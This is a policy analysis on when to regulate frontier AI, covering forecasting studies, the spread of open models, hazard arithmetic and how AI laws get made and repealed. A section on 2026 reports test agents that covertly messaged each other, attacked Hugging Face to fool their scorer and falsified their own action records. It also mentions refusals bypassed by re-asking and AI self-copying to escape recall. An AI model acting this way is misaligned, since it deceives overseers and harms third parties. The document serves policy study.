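In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people for figures like those in the regulator's table. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the exercise. Eleven of the participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. The other eleven were experts who were worried about AI.

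At the start, the median sceptic saw a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median concerned participant put the chance at 25 per cent. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk.

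Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, might change people's minds. The institute then collected forecasts on the most promising questions. The table shows five of these, with each group's median estimates of the chance of a "yes" and of the risk of catastrophe given each answer.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
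|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Will developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power? | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
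| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will there be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models adopting subgoals such as acquiring resources? | 65% | 21% / 21% | 14% | 0.15% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together exactly.)

The last question had no value for the median participant in either group. One concerned participant explained that such demonstrations were not very hard to produce, which is the same weakness that model organisms have.

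The question about copying and shutdown narrowed the disagreement between the two sides the most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant at 22.9 per cent. A "yes" would move the concerned participant to 30.5 per cent and a "no" to 19.4 per cent, while the sceptic would barely move. The expected gap between them shrinks by about 5 per cent, or roughly one percentage point, and most of the convergence would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing. With the example's threshold of 10 per cent, neither answer would change either person's decision, so even the best question for narrowing the disagreement would not help a regulator who shared either person's estimate decide whether to act.

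The participants' figures are for the worst possible outcome, though, and for a harm that large the threshold might be far below 10 per cent, so a sceptic whose estimate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent could cross it. One sceptic already thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, so for that person the gap between the camps hardly mattered to policy.

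Some questions were more informative to individuals. For at least half of the people in each group, at least one question was 5 to 10 per cent as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For a concerned participant at 25 per cent, this is like a question with a one in five chance of lowering their estimate of the risk to 6.2 per cent and a four in five chance of raising it to 29.7 per cent. In the invented example, learning the answer would be worth about 0.8 to a regulator at 25 per cent, because the lower estimate would let them drop the rule. A rare but decisive finding can be worth more than a steady supply of mildly informative ones. The weak study, for example, resolves slightly more uncertainty than this question but is worth nothing to a regulator at 20 per cent, because neither of its results would move their estimate across the threshold.

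These figures probably understate what a delay until 2030 would reveal, because the institute did not ask how people would respond if several questions came out the same way. Participants also spent no more than ten minutes on most forecasts. But the two groups' favourite questions differed so much that research aimed at one group's doubts would often not change the other's mind. For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which suggests that participants expected important evidence but could not say what it would be.

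In the institute's second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers tried to find better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's estimate of a risk and branches at each indicator event, with a new estimate at the end of every branch. Eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts then rated a selection of the questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of near-extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25 per cent, and the experts' was 16.8 per cent. The superforecasters rated the new questions due to resolve in 2030 as nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

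The 2030 question that both groups ranked first asked whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimates by 13 on average and the experts' by 1.9, but most of the superforecasters' average increase comes from one person, who would have gone from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030, averaging 5.9 per cent of the maximum possible information compared with 0.6 per cent. If the experts are right, a delay of a few years would end before most of the useful evidence arrived.

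McCaslin and colleagues also provide rare evidence of how much beliefs change. Seven of the superforecasters answered in July 2023 and again in the first half of 2024. Five kept their estimates, one raised theirs from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent. Events in those months, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have persuaded those two. In August 2024 the institute opened its four most informative questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that also collects forecasts of the final outcome given each answer.

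### What 2026 revealed

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications.

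One of the questions in *Conditional Trees* closely resembles July's events. It asked whether, after a costly incident before 2030, developers or experts would conclude that a leading company's AI had behaved deceptively. The experts thought this 66 per cent likely and the superforecasters 32 per cent. It is debatable whether July's events meet the question's detailed wording. If they do, and both groups update as they said they would, the experts' average estimate would rise from 16.8 to roughly 18.5 per cent and the superforecasters' from 0.25 to roughly 0.8 per cent. Even events this dramatic would therefore leave the two groups about as far apart as they were in 2023.

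Some people close to the events changed their views much more. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators lists five things she had got wrong before she saw the evidence. She had not expected so many agents, so much messaging between them, such determined attempts to alter records, or that agents would sacrifice their own chances of passing to help the others. She had also assumed that they were after the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to work those out. She now thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of early 2026 to a full AI takeover. OpenAI described it as a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*.

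Nobody at OpenAI intended the behaviour, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It is harder to tell whether the incident makes the dangerous state more likely, because several features of the case would lead one to expect trouble in the safe state too. Unintended faults in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's own inquiry found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, with hiding information and influencing the evaluator as useful means to that end.

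Even if these explanations are right, a system that hacks into another company because it pursues a passing test score too persistently can still do catastrophic harm, and commercial pressure gives developers a reason to train for persistence. But this fault might be easier to correct than a stable goal of escaping human control. Someone who thinks safe-state systems would have behaved this way two-thirds as often as dangerous-state ones has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and should raise their probability of the dangerous state from 20 to 27 per cent. Someone who thinks they would have done so only a sixth as often has a ratio of 6, and should go from 20 to 60 per cent. A sceptic who started at 1 per cent would end up below 6 per cent with either ratio and would still reject the rule in the example.

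The attack also complicates the usual worry that a system will behave better when it recognises a test. These agents knew they were in a test and behaved worse because of it. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their misconduct was an attempt to evade that check. Misconduct in a recognisable test may therefore reveal as little about behaviour in ordinary use as a clean result does.

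Knowing where the behaviour came from would best separate the two readings. It would favour the safe state if OpenAI could trace the behaviour to particular training runs and remove it by changing them, and the dangerous state if the behaviour came back in a new form after each correction. The investigators could not pursue this because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded any wider pattern of incidents and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

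METR thinks a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That is short compared with the delays governments usually discuss. If outsiders are allowed to examine the training, a three-month delay could easily reveal more than a year without that access.

Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden more from human investigators if they had tried. In the regulator's table, two quiet years brought the probability of danger below 10 per cent. It would take seven quiet years if dangerous systems learned to hide half of what tests would have caught and half of the incidents they caused, while the figures for the safe state stayed the same.

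## How fast deployment and the spread of capabilities become irreversible

The longer a government waits for evidence, the higher the lock-in probability *q*, the chance that a rule will come too late. How fast *q* rises depends on what companies, thieves and customers do with AI systems during the delay, because some of those actions are easy to undo and others are irreversible.

### From training to dependence

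Training a system is the easiest step to undo. The developer holds the only copies of the weights and can delete them, although its staff still know how to rebuild the system.

A company's internal use of an AI system can be hard to reverse. The company can cut off its staff's access in minutes, but by then the system may have written software that the company runs on, or prepared training data for its successor. If the system turned out to be misaligned, engineers would have to check all that work, and they might no longer know which parts the system had done.

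When a company sells access to a model through its own servers, customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, lists what the developer can still do at this stage: detect and stop misuse, improve its safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who uses the model, and withdraw it.

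The US government forced such a withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order did not include specific details of the security concern, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) posted the next day. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the situation between the company and the administration as "a fragile truce".

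So a government can take a leading model offline worldwide within hours, as long as one company holds the weights and obeys. But the suspension could not retrieve anything users had produced with Fable 5 in its first three days. It also did little about the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company beyond the reach of the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though other laboratories could check it.

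Competitors kept releasing models while Fable 5 was suspended. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the excitement over one of them, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

This reversal was easy in one respect, because hardly anyone can have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models were still running. The case also concerned misuse, and nobody claimed that Fable 5 was pursuing its own goals, so it does not show how a withdrawal would go if the system tried to prevent it.

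If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can switch off its own copy but not the thief's. The thief may keep the weights secret, which would limit the number of copies. The developer may not know about the theft, in which case a government could impose a rule that the theft has already made useless.

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over it. AISI points out that anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. Users may also be able to bypass the safeguards without removing them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers mostly got around the refusals by asking again a few times. The developer's last chance to reconsider is just before publication, and that period can be short. In August 2026, Z.ai found GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting security flaws that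 it held back the weights for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Testing a model before publishing its weights also can't fully establish what it will later be able to do, because people can train it further. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's documentation, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities, and Z.ai says this ability "developed faster than we expected". Few people who download a model have Z.ai's skill or computing power, but it would take only a few to add dangerous abilities.

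A model's capabilities can spread even if its developer keeps the weights private. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and a company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. A developer that provides access only through its servers can withdraw the model, but this may not reverse the spread, because a competitor may already have collected the answers.

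Economic dependence differs from the other steps because it is always physically possible to undo. A hospital can switch off the system that schedules its operations, but doing so becomes harder as staff forget the old procedure and suppliers adapt to the new one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Most could probably manage without one for a few weeks, as Fable 5's users did. Dependence becomes a form of lock-in only when a government that could shut a system down would rather accept the danger than the disruption.

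### How far behind the open models are

Researchers can date the publication of a model's weights more exactly than any other step in the spread of capabilities, so the best measurements of that spread compare open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

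Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, so the comparison omits them. Interconnects adds that the index tests models in simple, standard set-ups instead of the software developers train them to work with, so it may misjudge what open or closed models can do in practice.

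AISI measured only hacking skills. It gave the models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally require at least ten years' experience, and asked them to attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

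Open models can also be much cheaper to run. An attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far, cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

The networks had no defenders, so the results do not show how often an attack would succeed against a well-protected company. AISI also warns against applying the results to other abilities, or assuming that open models will soon match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

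Later results support that warning. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting vulnerabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind in hacking skills, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. Epoch AI's general index does not show the gap shrinking either, since open models had lagged by about three months on average between 2023 and late 2025. Planning for a lag of four to seven months is safer than assuming that the gap is closing.

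A single model's lag behind closed models can differ between skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, which puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

All these lags start when a company releases its closed model, so a government that learns of a dangerous ability earlier, during the company's internal testing, has more time than the lag alone.

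### How fast the computing requirement falls

A government cannot recall a published method, but it may be able to control the large amounts of computing power that training requires. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a rule covers only training runs above a fixed size, smaller runs will eventually be enough to produce dangerous systems. The government can lower the threshold, but in the end people could train such systems on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, limits on computing power would no longer work.

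The range of estimates makes an enormous difference to how long that would take.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Share still needed after one year | Share still needed after two years | Time to fall to one-hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10% | 1% | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7% | 0.03% | 13 to 14 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and estimates 16 to 60. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, equivalent to a roughly three-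 to fourfold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as "quite unreliable".

Even a correct estimate of the average rate of algorithmic progress could mislead a regulator who worries about small, hidden clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more computing the larger the training run is. If so, someone with a small cluster would benefit much less than the average. Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, and people without that data would miss those gains.

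These estimates also describe the cost of matching a level of ability that someone has already reached. They do not show how soon anyone will reach a new level, what it costs to run the finished system, or whether the people catching up can get the chips.

### When a misaligned system is beyond recall

The lags and the computing estimates measure what systems can do. If GLM-5.2 is as good at hacking as an older Claude model, we can't tell from that whether it shares any fault in that model's goals. This matters because *q* concerns harm from misalignment, while most of the evidence on diffusion concerns misuse.

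The spread of a dangerous capability is enough to create a risk of misuse. Some of the people who download a model that can break into power grids will want to use it for that, whatever goals the model has. The risk from misalignment depends instead on whether a particular misaligned system keeps running where nobody can stop it. Competitors could match the hacking ability of a company's misaligned system within months, and the company could still withdraw that system as long as it held the only copies.

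Model weights can do harm only if somebody supplies hardware and electricity and connects the system to something it can damage. So publishing a misaligned system's weights is irreversible only if enough people keep running the system after a warning. Many would stop, because a system that ignores its instructions is a nuisance or a danger to its operator. Others would not believe the warning, or would keep running a profitable system that harmed other people. The developer could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct the system for every customer at once.

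For a while, hardware limits how many operators can run a leading model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of leading models within a year. But the small model that catches up is usually a different system with different training, so it may lack the leading model's fault, and it may have faults of its own.

A system might also become impossible to recall without anyone publishing or stealing it, by copying itself to outside computers and obtaining the money or access to keep running there. The diffusion lag does not affect this risk, because a system capable of this might do it on its first day of internal use, months before any open model had matched its skills.

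Finally, the same fault could appear in many systems that share no weights. If a common way of training agents rewards them for exploiting their environment, each company that uses it may produce its own version of the fault. Withdrawing one system would achieve little, but the companies could still change their training, so the fault would be less permanent than one in a model whose weights had been published.

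An open release therefore raises *q*, but a four-month lag in hacking skills does not make *q* 100 per cent after four months. To estimate *q*, a regulator needs to know how likely the misaligned system itself is to get out of control, by any route, before the delay ends.

### From a monthly risk to a lock-in probability

Suppose that, if the dangerous state holds, there is a chance *h* each month that the harm becomes impossible to prevent, given that prevention was still possible at the start of the month. This chance is called a hazard. If it is constant and operates continuously, the probability that prevention is still possible after *T* months is exp(−*hT*), and the lock-in probability is

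*q* = 1 − exp(−*hT*).

In the example, a provisional rule is better than waiting once *q* exceeds 12.5 per cent, and even a permanent rule is better once *q* exceeds 21.5 per cent. The formula converts these thresholds into lengths of time. The hazards in the table, like the rest of the example, are invented, because nobody has measured one for misaligned AI.

| Monthly hazard | *q* after 6 months | *q* after 12 months | *q* after 24 months | Time until *q* is 12.5% | Time until *q* is 21.5% |
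|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 27 months | 48 months |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 13 months | 24 months |
| 3% | 16% | 30% | 51% | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 45% | 70% | 91% | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |

Two people who both call the monthly risk "small" can disagree about a one-year delay because one means 1 per cent and the other means 3. The regulator should wait out the year with no rule in force if the risk is 1 per cent, but should impose a provisional rule from the start if it is 3 per cent.

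If theft, publication, self-copying and dependence are separate risks, the total hazard is the sum of their hazards. A government can then gain time by reducing whichever is easiest to reduce. If the total is 3 per cent a month and better security cuts it to 2 per cent, *q* takes 6.7 months instead of 4.5 to reach 12.5 per cent.

These times are calculated with the rule's cost during the delay fixed at 2 and the quality of the evidence fixed at its original level, however long the delay lasts. A longer delay would save more of the rule's cost and would probably produce a better study, so the table makes long delays look worse than they are.

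Suppose the rule costs 2 for each year it is in force, while its total cost remains 10. Waiting then saves about 0.17 a month, and lock-in adds about 16*h* a month to the average loss. Waiting is better as long as *h* is below about 1 per cent, or 1.2 per cent for a delay of two years. Under this assumption, the regulator should focus less on the length of the delay than on whether each month of it adds more to the average loss than it saves on the rule.

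A constant hazard is also unlikely. The hazard jumps when a company publishes weights or gives a system access to important networks, and it rises over years as dependence builds up. The formula still works if *hT* is replaced by the sum of the monthly hazards. If the hazard is 0.5 per cent a month in the first year and 3 per cent in the second, *q* is 6 per cent after one year and 34 per cent after two. A government that got through the first year safely would be wrong to conclude that waiting a second year carries the same risk.

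The diffusion lag gives governments more time to prevent misuse. Suppose a dangerous skill has a 3 per cent chance each month of appearing in a closed system, that open models acquire it six months later, and that harm comes only through the open models. The probability of lock-in stays at zero for six months and reaches 12.5 per cent after about ten and a half months, compared with four and a half without the lag. Once the skill has appeared, though, a government has only six months to stop it from spreading, and one that spends a year gathering evidence will almost certainly be too late.

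### Whether societies can adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, because people and organisations change their habits slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric power. Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers there demand more proof. On this view, most harms will appear gradually, giving societies time to adapt.

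They also argue that policies that try to keep AI in a few hands are brittle because the knowledge spreads anyway, and that governments should make society more resilient, for example by improving the defences that every attacker has to get through. On this view, the evidence on diffusion weakens the case for early rules. If open models catch up within months whatever the government does, a rule on leading developers averts less harm, which raises the action threshold.

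Gradual adoption is a good reason to expect economic dependence on AI to grow slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the other routes to lock-in to be slow. Someone can steal a model's weights, or a company can publish them, before the economy has reorganised around AI. For example, hackers could have a model within six months even if hospitals take 20 years to rely on AI.

People disagree about how well defenders cope in those months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A report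 that Epoch AI published in late October supports Papadatos. It found that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes for the Firefox browser, which revealed the weaknesses they repaired, to build working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

Adaptation can still change the decision. If adaptation halved the harm in the example from 100 to 50, *q* would have to reach 25 per cent before a provisional rule became better than waiting. At a hazard of 1 per cent a month, the government could wait about 29 months instead of 13. At 3 per cent, it could wait nearly ten months instead of four and a half.

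It is harder to say whether adaptation would help that much with misalignment. Stronger passwords and faster repairs protect against a misaligned system as well as against a criminal, and resilience helps even if the government never finds out which state it is in. But such defences mostly protect against intruders, and they do much less against a system that already has access because a company or ministry gave it.

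Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people should not give AI systems that kind of access. In a joint essay in late 2025, they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years, agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. If companies and governments followed that advice, the hazard would be much lower and a long delay in regulation much safer. But competition gives them a reason not to follow it, and if they would do so only under a binding rule, the case for waiting is weaker.

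## How long rules take to make and how hard they are to undo

Governments take time to turn evidence into a rule, and the evidence protects nobody until they do. They also take time to remove an unnecessary rule, which keeps costing money in the meantime. In the 1990s, economists studying climate policy worked out how these two delays should affect the timing of a decision.

### Lasting damage and wasted investment

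Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between two mistakes that a society cannot undo and might make while it is still learning how much harm global warming will do. The risk of emitting greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for generations is a reason to emit less during that time, while the risk of paying for pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary is a reason to build fewer of them.

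Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modelled a government that can cut emissions permanently, at a cost it never gets back, while the harm done by each ton of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably. A conventional cost-benefit study would recommend acting as soon as the expected harm avoided equals the cost. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the harm is *k*/(*k* − 1) times as high. If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

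*k* = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²),

where ρ is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm varies from year to year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the government should wait for 1.4 times the conventional level if σ is 10 per cent, twice the level if it is 20 per cent, and 3.7 times if it is 40 per cent.

Lasting damage, by contrast, favors acting earlier. In another version of the model, the government should act once pollution reaches about 13 million tons if 2 per cent of it disappears each year, but at 6.7 million tons if it never disappears. Greater uncertainty raises both thresholds, because acting permanently commits society to the cost of lower emissions, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

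That last step applies to AI only some of the time. A month of waiting is like a month of ordinary emissions unless somebody publishes or steals a dangerous model's weights, after which it may be too late to prevent the harm. Pindyck also assumes that none of the policy's cost can be recovered, which he concedes may be extreme. His argument for waiting is weaker for rules that are easier to withdraw.

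The prospect of better evidence does not always justify more caution about lasting damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming does not meet the known conditions for justifying that caution. They also adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less now if it expects to learn more. An irreversible step limits a later decision only if, after bad news, people would want to go back further than they can. Governments can still cut future emissions after bad news about the climate, but if a model's weights have been published before the bad news arrives, there may be no later restraint that makes up for the release.

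The economist Charles Sims writes that political inflexibility and sunk costs together often matter more than the irreversibility of environmental damage. Whether that is true of AI depends on how hard AI rules are to change.

### Lawmaking as an investment

*The value of waiting in lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) treats a law as an investment that a legislature can postpone. The legislature cannot recover the cost of making the law if it turns out badly, and the law's benefits are uncertain, so a positive net present value is not enough to justify passing it today. According to Fagan and Khan, this model favours delay when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and its immediate benefits are small.

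AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The costs of lawmaking are certainly sunk, and a rule on frontier models may well be worth more as the models become more capable. The legal environment is probably not becoming more certain. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Congress still had no consensus in December on the core of a law, or on whether it should override state rules. The familiar dispute about lock-in is over whether the immediate benefits are small.

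Drafting a law usually costs much less than complying with it, and companies may have to pay for compliance early. In the invented example, the rule costs 2 during the delay and 8 afterwards, and a regulator who repeals it after a quiet result saves the whole 8. But companies might have to spend part of that 8 at the start, on testing facilities or audit staff. A quiet result still leaves a 5.9 per cent chance of danger, so repeal brings an average loss of 5.9. If companies have already spent more than about 2.1 of the 8, repeal saves less than 5.9, and the regulator should keep the rule. Early costs alone can therefore make a rule permanent, even if nobody lobbies to keep it.

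### How sticky AI rules have been

Governments have so far loosened AI rules quite readily. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024, then in August 2025 delayed its start from February to June 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after securing amendments that cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

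The largest case is the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the original Act. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on time.

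Companies can abandon their own promises even faster. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is poor evidence about how hard laws are to repeal, because Anthropic could change its policy without anyone else's agreement.

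A technical choice in a rule can survive as precedent after the rule is repealed. Biden's order, since revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same threshold, and so do SB 53, which California passed a year later, and the RAISE Act. The threshold is now law in two states, although developers have since found ways to improve models without more training.

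Companies also try to shape the rules they will have to follow. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill that borrows language from California's laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would override some state laws and bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. If Congress passed it and the limits proved too weak, states could not strengthen them in the areas the bill covers. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. By December the three leading bills left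 stronger state laws alone, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

A federal statute would probably be the hardest rule to undo, because repealing it would face the same obstacles as passing it. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January. That is four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

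These cases suggest that *r*, the chance that repeal fails after a quiet result, is low for executive orders and for duties that have not yet started. They provide little evidence about statutes in force, because SB 53 has applied for less than a year and no legislature has seriously tried to repeal a law like it. The regulator in the example does not need a precise value of *r*. A provisional rule is better than waiting when the lock-in probability *q* is above 13.4 per cent if *r* is 10 per cent, or above 20.6 per cent if *r* is 90 per cent.

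But these governments loosened their rules to help companies, to avoid confusion or because the party in power had changed, not because research had shown that AI was safe. Rules that weaken this easily might also lapse after an alarm. Each percentage point of that chance adds 0.13 to the provisional rule's average loss, about nine times the 0.014 added by each percentage point of *r*. If the chance of a lapse is above 11 per cent, a permanent rule is better than a provisional one, provided it really would be permanent. A government that waits has a similar problem, since it may fail to act after an alarm.

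### From bill to force

The laws already passed give some idea of how long a government needs.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Frontier duties begin | Months from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 |

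SB 53 took longer than its own dates suggest, because it followed a failed bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. Counting from its introduction, California took 23 months to bring safety rules into force. The earlier work still helped. Wiener added the main safety provisions to SB 53 only in July 2025, after Bommasani and colleagues had published their report, and those provisions took effect six months later. In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits it requires do not begin until 2028, at least 17 months later.

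The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The duties began 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could enforce them after 45 months.

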